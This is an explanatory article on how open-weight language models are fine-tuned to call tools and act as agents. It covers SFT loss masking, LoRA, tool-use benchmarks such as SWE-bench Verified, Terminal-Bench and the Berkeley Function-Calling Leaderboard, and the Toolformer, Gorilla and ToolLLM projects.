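# Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Models to Use Tools and Act as Agents

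## How a language model calls tools and how fine-tuning changes it

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model outputs only text, so it depends on other software to search the web, change a file or cancel an order. That software treats part of the output as an instruction, known as a tool call, and carries it out. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it makes a call, takes in the result and produces the next call until the task is done.

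Developers train general models on enormous amounts of text and then fine-tune them, which means training them further for particular uses. Customers of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, can reach it only through servers that the developer or its partners control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it or take it back. Researchers have been fine-tuning open-weight models to use tools since 2023, and the basic mechanics have changed little.

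### One task from start to finish

Suppose a shop has connected a model to two functions. The prompt then contains a description of each function, usually in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```json
[{"name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up an order by its number",
  "parameters": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}}},
 {"name": "track_parcel",
  "description": "Get the expected delivery date of a parcel",
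  "parameters": {"tracking_code": {"type": "string"}}}]
```

A customer asks whether order 4417 has shipped and when it will arrive. The model produces a line of reasoning, perhaps that the order record has to come first, and then a call:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}
```

So far nothing has happened in the shop's systems. The program that runs the model, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers), finds the call in the output, often by looking for special markers that the model learned in training to put around calls. The harness checks that a function with that name exists, runs it, and appends the result, `{"status": "shipped", "tracking_code": "ZX-902"}`, to the text. It then runs the model again on all the text so far.

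The text now includes a tracking code that wasn't in the question, and the model uses it in its next call: `{"name": "track_parcel", "arguments": {"tracking_code": "ZX-902"}}`. The harness runs this call too and appends `{"expected": "2026-12-09"}`. The model then writes an ordinary sentence telling the customer to expect the parcel on 9 December. Because this output contains no call, the harness ends the loop.

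Larger agents work the same way with more tools and many more rounds. The MiroMind Team (2025), in *MiroThinker*, built a research agent on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, with web search, a page reader and a Linux machine for running commands and code. It can make up to 600 calls on a single task. Its context window, the longest text the model can take in at once, holds 256,000 tokens. That is about 430 tokens for each of 600 calls, including the reasoning and the result, and one web page can easily be longer. The harness therefore keeps all the reasoning and calls but blanks out older tool results, leaving only the most recent (five in the team's tests). The team found no loss of performance from this.

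### What the model learns from a trajectory

The full record of one attempt at a task is a trajectory. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, write it as

τ = (u₁, a₁, o₁, u₂, a₂, o₂, …, y)

where each u is a piece of reasoning, each a is an action (the tool call), each o is an observation (the tool's result) and y is the final answer. The shop example has two such triplets and an answer. A survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, adds the state of the environment to this picture: a call returns a result and may also change the state. Looking up an order changes nothing. Cancelling one does, and every later step then starts from a different situation, which the agent may have no means of undoing.

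Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on a collection of good trajectories, often produced by a stronger model. The stronger model is then called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. For each recorded token, the training software computes the probability that the student assigns to it given all the preceding tokens, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. The loss is near zero when the probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls. The software then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss.

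Part of the trajectory did not come from a model at all, however. The shop's database produced the tracking code, and no amount of training would let a model guess it. Trainers therefore multiply each token's loss by a mask m, which is 1 for the tokens that the model itself has to produce and 0 for the rest:

L = − Σ mₙ · ln p(hₙ | x, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and hₙ is the n-th token of the recorded trajectory. A few tokens from the shop example, with invented probabilities and each item treated as a single token, show what the mask does:

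| Token | Origin | Probability | −ln p | Mask | Counted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_order | model | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4417 | model | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| shipped | tool | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| ZX-902 | tool | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | 0 |
| track_parcel | model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| ZX-902 | model | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |

The counted loss is 1.53. Without the mask it would be 10.74, and 86% of that would come from two tokens that the model cannot predict. Training would then push the model mostly towards inventing plausible database records, which an agent should not do. Later predictions still depend on the masked tokens, so the tracking code adds nothing to the loss when the database returns it but does add to it when the model has to copy it into the next call.

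SFT therefore needs no working tools. In *MiroThinker*, the training software runs no tools at this stage, and their recorded results are already in the text. The student also learns to copy whatever is in the data, including mistakes. The MiroMind Team found that even trajectories from leading models contained repetitions, wrong tool names and malformed arguments, and it filtered or repaired these before training.

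Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. By a common rule of thumb, it needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the training software stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte processor. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. It adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The resulting adapter is a small file that developers can share separately or merge into the model. Because the correction to each matrix is limited to that low rank, it may not be able to represent some changes.

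Full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in which parameters they train. Either can be used with SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), which differ in what the model learns from. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce recorded trajectories, including any it could not have found by itself. In RL, the model attempts the tasks itself, a program scores the outcomes, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more probable.

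Training a model to copy good examples, as SFT does, does not always help. Du and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and averaged their results over three sets of tool-use tests. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 25.9 as released, 22.7 after SFT, 26.9 after a standard form of RL, and 35.8 after the researchers' own method, which combines SFT and RL. They attribute the drop after SFT to its tying the model to one reference path where several would have worked. The study covers only two small models and one collection of traces, and other projects report large gains from SFT alone, so the result is better treated as a reason to check the training data than as evidence against SFT in general. Many developers use SFT and RL in sequence. The MiroMind Team began with SFT, and the RL at the end of its training added a further 8 to 10 points on average for its 30-billion-parameter model.

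### Format, choice and staying on course

"Tool use" covers three different skills. The most basic is formatting the call correctly. The harness cannot run a call with an unclosed bracket or a missing required field, but it can compensate for some formatting mistakes by returning an error message and letting the model try again.

Function calling, in the narrower sense, means choosing the right function from the list and filling in its arguments correctly. A call to `track_parcel` that passes the order number 4417 instead of the tracking code is wrong even though it is valid JSON. Much of the early work focused on this skill, and the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard began as a test of it.

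A model must also stay on course over a long task, which means working in a sensible order, detecting failures, keeping to the original question and stopping at the right moment. The MiroMind Team reports that its model often tried to run something on the Linux machine before starting it, and that after RL it made more calls than before, some of them redundant. Xu and colleagues report that general models without special tuning frequently fall short in all three respects.

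Staying on course is the hardest of these because the chance of failure grows with every step. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. An agent that made 600 calls per task at 99% would finish about one task in 400. To finish half its tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.88% of steps. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on single calls and still fail nearly all long tasks.

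The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every failure is final, and neither assumption is quite true. Xu and colleagues point out that early wrong decisions accumulate in a simple sequence of steps, so one misreading at the start can spoil all the later steps that depend on it. But many failures can be repaired, because a command that fails usually returns an error message, which the agent can use to try something else. If an agent fails at 5% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five of those failures, its effective failure rate falls to 1%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Repairing those failures helps as much as avoiding them would, but recovery is hard to teach by imitation because a teacher's clean trajectory rarely contains the mistakes that the student will make.

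### Three benchmarks and the level of late 2026

Tests of agents score the end result and mostly ignore the steps that led to it. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of 500 real issues from an older, larger set. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Most of the issues are small, with 455 of the 500 classed as less than an hour's work on the leaderboard of Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

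Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Merrill, Shaw and colleagues present in *Terminal-Bench* (2026), is a broader set of 89 tasks for an agent at a computer's command line. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests to check the outcome. In one task, which Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reproduces, the agent must train a text classifier on a set of Yelp reviews. The finished file must be under 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent has not seen, with no partial credit.

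The third benchmark, tau-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, tests customer service. A second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to help while following a written policy. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state. The benchmark also measures consistency by counting how often an agent solves the same task on every one of several attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page lists newer versions, including a telecom version in which agent and customer must both act to fix a fault, and a banking version with a large and disorderly knowledge base. Because the versions and domains differ, a tau-bench score means little unless both are stated.

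The best models are near the maximum score on the two coding benchmarks or well on their way to it. For each benchmark, Vals AI used the same harness for nearly all models, which makes its figures easier to compare than those developers publish about their own models.

| Benchmark and date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Qwen 3.8 27B | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 1 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 97.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 96.4% | 86.0% | Vals AI |
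| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 1 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 87.6% | Kimi K3, 80.9% | 58.4% | Vals AI |

The gap at the top of SWE-bench Verified is three issues out of 500, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on it because the scores no longer differ enough to tell models apart. Open-weight models have improved quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, solved 33.6% of the issues in the same harness, while Qwen 3.8 27B solved 86.0%. The Qwen model has only 27 billion parameters, which is small enough for small research groups to fine-tune.

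A high score on one of these benchmarks doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solves 96.4% of the Python issues but only 54.7% of the terminal tasks, fewer than the much smaller Qwen model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, is more even, solving 93.4% of the Python issues and 80.9% of the terminal tasks. In a separate test of coding agents on Ruby on Rails, a framework for web applications, Kimi K3 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 58 (Ruby on Rails, 2026).

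The terminal-task scores in the table are for Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) made this version by changing 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of which had instructions that did not match their tests or allowed too little computing power. The changes had little effect on strong models' scores. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT 5.5 a score of 73.2% on the older version, against 76.4% on the newer one, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.5% on both. Results on 2.0 and 2.1 can therefore be compared, allowing for a difference of a few points.

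Harnesses matter much more. On version 2.1, Vals AI measured 76.4% for GPT 5.5 in Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness, and 57.3% in Codex, OpenAI's own. The Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard has the order reversed, with 78.2% in Terminus 2 and 83.4% in Codex. The two testers' Codex scores differ by 26 points, although the model is the same and the harness is nominally the same. Vals AI's runs in Codex took less than half as long as those in Terminus 2, so a lower effort setting may be the cause, though that is a guess. SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness. Scores measured by the research group Epoch AI improved significantly in February 2026, after it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits. A gain of a few points from fine-tuning is convincing only if the starting model (the released model before fine-tuning) ran in the same harness under the same settings.

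A score near 90% does not mean that an agent has mastered the command line. When the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0 with 74 harder tasks, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 83.8% to 33.8%. The open-weight GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5.1%. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and set an eight-hour limit for each task. By late November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on version 4.0 at 67.2%, according to Artificial Analysis, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

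Most research on fine-tuning uses much smaller models and the older benchmarks. A fine-tuned model that solves half of SWE-bench Verified would have been impressive in early 2025, but by September 2026 it would have been 36 points behind a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone could fine-tune.

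## Toolformer and Gorilla: teaching a model to make single calls

Most methods for fine-tuning open-weight models to use tools go back to two projects from 2023. Toolformer, published in February by researchers at Meta, taught a small model to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into ordinary text. Gorilla, published in May by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft Research, taught another small model to pick the right call from a catalogue of 1,645. Both models made a single call per request and could not use the result to plan a second one. Newer models have replaced them, but the Gorilla team's way of scoring calls is still used in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which developers cite when they release a model.

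### How Toolformer selected its training data

Before Toolformer, developers either collected large numbers of human-written examples of tool use or wrote a prompt for one task where they already knew which tool the model would need. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn from ordinary text, with only a handful of written examples per tool. They started from GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web pages. Suppose one page contains the sentence "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and still carries trains." The aim was to turn sentences like this into training examples of the following kind:

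```
The Forth Bridge opened in [QA("When did the Forth Bridge open?") → 1890] 1890 and still carries trains.
```

GPT-J itself proposed the calls. The researchers gave it a prompt with a few annotated sentences, followed by the new text. At each position in the new text, they computed the probability of the marker that opens a call. By default they kept up to five positions where that probability was above 5%, and sampled up to five calls at each. Software then ran every call and recorded the result. Many of these calls were useless, so the researchers needed a way to sort them without human judges.

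They kept a call only if its result made the next words easier to predict. For a call at position i, the software computes a weighted loss over the tokens that follow:

Lᵢ(z) = − Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · ln p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = i, i+1, …

Here the x's are the tokens of the original text and z is some extra text placed in front of it. The weights add up to one. The first token after the call has a weight of 5/15, the next 4/15, and so on down to 1/15 for the fifth and zero after that. The researchers then compare two losses:

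L⁺ = Lᵢ(the call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of Lᵢ(nothing) and Lᵢ(the call without its result)

They keep the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where the threshold τ is 1.0 for most tools. Suppose that the loss on "1890 and still carries trains" is 2.3 with nothing in front, 2.1 with only the question, and 0.9 with the question and its answer. Then L⁻ is 2.1, L⁺ is 0.9 and the difference is 1.2, so the call stays. If the answer had reduced the loss only to 1.3, the difference would have been 0.8 and the call would have gone. L⁻ takes the smaller of two losses because a question can give something away by itself. "When did the bridge open?" suggests that a year comes next, and the tool deserves no credit for that.

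A threshold of 1.0 is hard to meet. If the answer helps predict only the first token, which has a third of the weight, that token's probability must rise about 20-fold (e³) to lower the loss by 1.0. In the example, a rise from 0.7% to 25% for "1890" would account for the whole difference of 1.2.

The reduction in loss is only a proxy for a call's usefulness. Schick and colleagues give the example of a search for "Fast train success" that returned a passage about a rock song but reduced the loss by 0.92, just short of the threshold. A calendar call that supplied the date before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" reduced it by only 0.33, although they judged the call useful.

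The five tools produced very different amounts of training data:

| Tool | What it returns | Threshold | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A short answer from another language model | 1.0 | 18,526 |
| Wikipedia search | Short passages matching a search term | 1.0 | 60,974 |
| Calendar | The current date | 1.0 | 20,587 |
| Calculator | The result of basic arithmetic | 0.5 | 3,680 |
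| Translation | An English version of a phrase | 0.5 | 3,156 |

The researchers lowered the threshold for the calculator and the translator because so few calls passed. At 1.0, the calculator would have had 994 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on at most 25,000 examples per tool, for up to 2,000 steps of 128 examples each, using eight Nvidia A100 processors. The training text was ordinary web text with calls inserted. On plain text, the resulting model predicted the next word as well as a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on web text without calls.

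### What the calls were worth

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with the original GPT-J and with two much larger models, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, neither of which had any tools:

| Test | GPT-J, 6.7B | Toolformer, 6.7B | OPT, 66B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (fill in a missing fact) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 9.9 | 44.0 | 7.9 | 19.8 |
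| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| WebQuestions (general questions) | 18.5 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 29.0 |
| TriviaQA (general questions) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model 25 times its size, on tasks where a tool could supply the answer directly. For general questions, the researchers disabled the question-answering tool because it would have made the test trivial, leaving the model to rely on Wikipedia search. Toolformer improved less on these questions and still trailed GPT-3. The researchers blame a crude search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a query that returned nothing useful.

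Toolformer's arithmetic improved even without the calculator. With calls disabled, it scored 14.8 on ASDiv, about twice GPT-J's score, apparently because its training data contained so many worked sums. Calling the calculator added the remaining 25.6 points.

Schick and colleagues wanted Toolformer to learn when to call a tool as well as how, but the evidence that it learned when is weaker. A model normally outputs the most probable token, but they let Toolformer open a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most probable. With this rule, it used a tool on 98.1% of T-REx items and scored 53.5, compared with 40.3% and 47.8 without it. The model did show some judgement without the rule, since it mostly skipped calls on items it could answer unaided. On WebQuestions, however, it then called a tool only 8.5% of the time and scored 19.3, against 18.9 with no tools, so most of the gain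 from tools on that benchmark depended on the rule.

The benefit of tools also depended on model size. Toolformer repeated the experiment with four smaller models from the GPT-2 family and three of the tools. Models below about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing, except from Wikipedia search.

The most serious limit the researchers name is that Toolformer could not chain calls. They had sampled the calls for each tool separately, so the training text never contained a call that used the result of another. Toolformer could not have handled the shop example in the previous section, where the agent has to look up an order before it can track the parcel. The limit also mattered in a test with sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", where the right ending depends on the year. A sensible approach would be to get the date from the calendar and then include it in a question to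 the question-answering tool. Toolformer was also restricted to one call per input, and it used the calendar on 0.2% of these items.

Toolformer could not use a tool interactively either, for example by browsing search results or refining a query. Its decision to make a call often changed with the wording of the input and did not factor in how much computation the call would require. The method was also inefficient, as more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

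### Gorilla's catalogue of 1,645 calls

Toolformer's tools were few enough for the model to learn each one from thousands of examples. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) deals with a large set of tools that overlap and change. The researchers built a dataset, APIBench, from three public collections of machine-learning models, with 925 entries from Hugging Face, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 94 from Torch Hub. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) Each entry is a short piece of code that loads one model, such as `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, which loads an image classifier. They converted each model's published description into a record with fixed fields, such as the task, the call, its arguments and the model's measured performance.

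GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each of the 1,645 calls, producing 16,450 pairs of request and call from only 18 handwritten examples. For each call, the researchers showed it the documentation and three handwritten examples, and told it to invent realistic requests that the call would satisfy, without naming the call. In a typical request, a user was going to the zoo and wanted to track animals. Some requests added constraints, such as asking for an image classifier with fewer than 10 million parameters and at least 70% accuracy on a standard test.

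Patil and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on eight A100 processors. They trained one version to produce the call from the request alone. For another, they added the correct call's documentation to each request and instructed the model to use it for reference. After training, a retriever (a search program) would find the documentation, so the model could adapt to changes in a library without retraining.

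The researchers scored the answers by comparing syntax trees. A parser turns the generated code into a tree whose nodes are the function and its arguments, and a program looks for that tree among the trees of the 1,645 known calls. The comparison ignores optional arguments, such as `pretrained=True` in the example above, and the order and spacing of the text. Running the code would not have shown whether a call was correct, because more than 40 of the models can classify an image and many different calls would run without error.

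This gives three possible outcomes. A call that matches the reference entry is correct, and one that matches a different entry is an error. A call that matches no entry at all is an invention, or a hallucination in the researchers' terms. GPT-4 produced many of these, including a call to load a model named `your_model_name`. The table shows the percentage of correct calls, with the percentage of invented ones after the slash:

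| Documentation in the prompt | Model | Torch Hub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 | 38.7 / 36.6 | 19.8 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 78.7 |
| None | Gorilla | 59.1 / 7.0 | 71.7 / 11.0 | 83.8 / 5.4 |
| Found by a retriever | GPT-4 | 59.1 / 1.1 | 44.6 / 11.2 | 43.9 / 31.5 |
| Found by a retriever | Gorilla | 61.8 / 0 | 47.5 / 8.2 | 65.0 / 2.3 |
| Always the correct entry | GPT-4 | 66.1 / 0.5 | 85.1 / 10.6 | 55.9 / 38.0 |
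| Always the correct entry | Gorilla | 67.2 / 0 | 91.3 / 7.1 | 94.2 / 1.9 |

Without documentation, Gorilla was far more accurate than GPT-4 and produced far fewer nonexistent calls, but the comparison favored Gorilla. Patil and colleagues split the pairs of request and call between the training and test sets, and each call had ten requests, so most of the calls in the test had probably appeared in Gorilla's training as well. GPT-4 had only general knowledge of the three libraries. The older GPT-3.5 was a stronger rival than GPT-4, getting 48.4% right on Torch Hub and 41.8% on TensorFlow Hub. The Hugging Face results are instead biased against Gorilla, because the researchers gave the other models credit for naming the right domain, which is easier than producing the exact call.

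On Torch Hub, all four stronger models chose a wrong but existing call about a third of the time, even with the correct entry in the prompt. Such similar error rates point to a flaw in the test, perhaps requests that several calls would satisfy equally well, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

Documentation helped only when it matched the request. When BM25, a standard keyword search, retrieved the documentation, Gorilla's accuracy on Hugging Face was 17.0%, compared with 71.7% for the version that worked from the request alone. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also scored about 17% with BM25, so the keyword search probably limited all three models.

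Patil, Zhang and colleagues argue in the 2024 conference version of their paper that training with retrieved documentation teaches the model to judge that documentation and to fall back on its own knowledge when the search goes wrong. The 2023 results don't support this. The model trained with documentation got none of the calls right when it was given no documentation. Its training prompts always contained the correct entry, so it could do well on them by copying. To learn to distrust bad search results, it would need training examples that include them.

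### What replaced them

The Gorilla experiments also tested GPT-3.5, a general model that had never trained on the catalogue. With the correct entry in its prompt, it got 66.3% right on Torch Hub and 95.0% on TensorFlow Hub, practically the same as Gorilla. If a model can read a description of a function well enough to call it, there is little point in making it memorise the function. Since then, developers have put descriptions of the available functions in the prompt, as in the shop example, and trained models to work from whatever list the prompt contains.

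IBM's Granite function-calling model is an early example. In *Granite-Function Calling Model*, Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues (2024) point to evidence that models trained on Gorilla's data, and on similar datasets, do poorly with functions from other sources. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included about 160,000 examples from five datasets, all converted to the same JSON format. They also presented the same data as several tasks. In some, the model only had to name the right functions, or only had to extract the argument values from a conversation. In others, it had to continue a half-finished sequence of calls, or produce nested calls, in which the output of one function becomes an argument of the next. Toolformer's training text had no nested calls. The mixture also excluded output from OpenAI's models, which many companies could not safely use to train a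 commercial product.

Larger synthetic datasets such as ToolLLM and APIGen extended the approach to thousands of functions. Toolformer's method of annotating plain web text has largely disappeared, but much of the later work shares its main idea of selecting training data from a model's own attempts based on their measurable effect.

### The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard

APIBench tested only calls that load machine-learning models. In February 2024, the Gorilla team launched the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test that it has since extended three times. The release dates below come from G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, a copy of the project's public code and its notes.

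| Version | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | February 2024 | Single requests, including parallel calls and requests that no listed function fits |
| V2 | August 2024 | Functions and requests contributed by companies and other users |
| V3 | September 2024 | Conversations over several turns, with calls that change the state of a system |
| V4 | July 2025 | Web search, memory, and sensitivity to the format of the prompt |

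In a V1 task based on the shop example, a customer might ask about two parcels at once, and the model should make two parallel calls. In another, the customer might ask for a weather forecast, and the model should make no call because neither of the shop's two functions is relevant. V1 checks answers with syntax trees, as Gorilla did. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the check allows reordered arguments and formatting differences but is strict about types. The shop's order number is a string, so a call that passed the number 4417 instead of the text "4417" would fail.

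V2 kept this kind of task but changed the source of the requests. According to LLM Stats' *BFCL v2*, it has 2,251 live, user-contributed items, which should reduce the advantage of models that saw the older questions in training.

V3 needed a different check because a model can often complete a task correctly in more than one way, such as moving a document with one command or with three. It compares the state of the simulated system with the expected state, at the end of every turn according to EvalScope, a documentation site for evaluation software. The 800 conversations fall into four categories: a basic one, one with very long contexts, one in which a necessary function is missing, and one in which the user leaves out a necessary value, so that the model should ask for it.

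The weights in the overall score have changed along with the tasks. According to a guide by the GitHub user jonathanding, V4 gives 40% to the agentic tasks of web search and memory, 30% to multi-turn conversations, and 10% each to V1's curated single-turn tasks, V2's contributed ones, and the detection of irrelevant functions. A model that got everything right in the last three categories and nothing right in the others would score 30 out of 100.

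Open-weight models have caught up on this leaderboard. In March 2024, the Gorilla team's own model was the only non-proprietary model in the top ten (Willison, 2024, *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*). By December 2025, *Close the Loop* (2025) reported an overall V3 score of 70.9 for a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, against 70.6 for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 and 60.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Even the 7-billion-parameter version scored 61.7, slightly above GPT-5.2. Fine-tuning accounts for much of this. On the multi-turn part, the 32B model scored 59.0, against 32.0 for the baseline, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

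### Good single calls, poor long tasks

Single-call tests are not enough to conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model is a better agent than GPT-5.2. Such a test gives the model a short list of functions and a request that normally contains all the necessary values, and it ends once the model writes the call. The model never has to read a result, detect a failure or use information from ten steps earlier. Small error rates also compound over a long task, as the previous section showed.

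Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, found that the best models excel at single-turn calls, but memory and reasoning over long tasks remain open problems. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) observes that a model can score close to the maximum on the leaderboard's curated single-turn tasks and still fail its multi-turn ones. In an extreme case, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that EngGPT2, an Italian open model with 16 billion parameters, scored 1.00% on the multi-turn tasks. Its developers could not have seen this weakness from single-turn scores alone.

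Models trained specifically for function calling show the same limits on V4's agentic tasks. In the June 2026 results in Wizwand's *Tool-use Reasoning on BFCL V4*, Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7.1 on web search and memory. Salesforce's xLAM-2 8B, a fine-tuned version of that model, averaged 9.2, and ToolACE-2, another fine-tuned version, averaged 15.8. The highest average among the six entries was 18.

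Larger models did not reliably score higher. Wizwand's *Tool Use on BFCL Agentic v4 (out-of-distribution)* lists the 70-billion-parameter xLAM-2 at 13 on web search, against 32 for Qwen3-32B, a general model less than half its size. This shows that function-calling training is no substitute for a capable starting model, though it doesn't show that the training did any harm, because the two models had different starting models.

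The result of a single run of a multi-turn test also depends a good deal on chance. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran the open-weight Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking ten times on each of 400 of the V3 conversations. In 200 of them, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so for half of the tasks, one attempt gives little evidence of whether the model can do them reliably.

The multi-turn scores, which make up 30% of the V4 total, have a deeper problem. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 34.0% on the 800 conversations, below open models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters. The scoring may partly explain this. Two of the four categories remove one value or function from one turn of a basic conversation, so the right response at that turn is to ask the user or report what is missing. The leaderboard never scores that turn, so a model gets no credit for asking and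 loses points for guessing only if the guess causes an error later.

*Asking Earns Nothing* proposes scoring each altered conversation together with its original. The model should act when the request is complete and ask when it isn't, so always acting and always asking both score 50%. By this measure, the official score was a poor guide to how well a model chooses between acting and asking. The researchers made one change that pushed a model towards acting in both versions of a conversation. Its official score moved, but its ability to tell the two versions apart did not measurably change.

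Fine-tuning a model against this leaderboard can raise its score by making it act more readily, but an agent that cancels an order on a guessed number is worse than one that asks. Other tests directly measure the choice between acting and asking. *When2Call*, which the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) lists among benchmarks from 2025, scores whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, ask a follow-up question or do neither.

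## ToolLLM and APIGen: building large function-calling datasets

Real examples of function calling are scarce, and annotating them by hand is slow and expensive, so most developers generate their training data. They collect a large set of functions, have a language model invent requests that those functions could satisfy, have a model produce the calls, and discard the examples that fail. ToolLLM did this in 2023 with thousands of live web services. A year later, APIGen used fewer functions and put more effort into filtering out bad examples. Newer models long ago surpassed those trained on either dataset, but much of the later work follows the same steps.

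### From a marketplace of web services to 200,000 requests

Gorilla's catalogue held only calls that load machine-learning models, and its training data contained no real results. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that could use ordinary web services and read their responses. They used RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer services such as weather forecasts, sports results and hotel listings. Each service on RapidAPI is called a tool and can have several APIs, each of which does one thing.

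The researchers downloaded the documentation for 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs, tested the APIs, and removed those that did not work, responded slowly, or returned error messages or raw web pages. This left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, less than a third of the original number.

The researchers then chose sets of functions and had ChatGPT write requests for them, so that every request would have functions to match. For single-tool requests, they went through the tools one by one. For multi-tool requests, they drew two to five tools from the same RapidAPI category or collection, with at most three APIs from each, because randomly chosen tools rarely made sense together. In each prompt, they gave ChatGPT the documentation and three handwritten examples, and asked for ten requests with specific invented details, such as a street name instead of "an address". After removing requests that referred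 to nonexistent functions, they had 87,413 single-tool and about 110,000 multi-tool requests.

Requests written to fit a set of functions can be odd. One example in the researchers' prompt asks for cat facts and basketball news to help name a kitten after Kobe, and for a hotel to host a party for the kitten's birth. A model trained on such requests practices combining tools, but not necessarily in the combinations users want.

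### How the teacher model searched for a solution

The next step was to find a sequence of calls that satisfied each request. Even GPT-4 often failed at this in the usual agent loop, which follows a single path. After one wrong call, the model could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of attempts. Qin and colleagues therefore let their teacher model, ChatGPT, abandon a path and try another.

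At each step, ChatGPT wrote a short thought and a call, and the software sent the call to the live service and returned the response. ChatGPT also had two ways to finish: it could give a final answer or give up and restart. An invented example shows how a search might go:

```
"Will it rain at FC Porto's next home match?"
└─ next_match(team="FC Porto")           → Saturday 20:00, Porto
   ├─ forecast_city(city="Porto")        → error: service unavailable
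   │  └─ forecast_city(city="Oporto")    → error: service unavailable
   │     └─ give up
   └─ find_coordinates(place="Porto")    → 41.15, -8.61
      └─ forecast_point(41.15, -8.61)    → Saturday 20:00, 80% chance of rain
         └─ final answer: "Probably, so take a raincoat."
```

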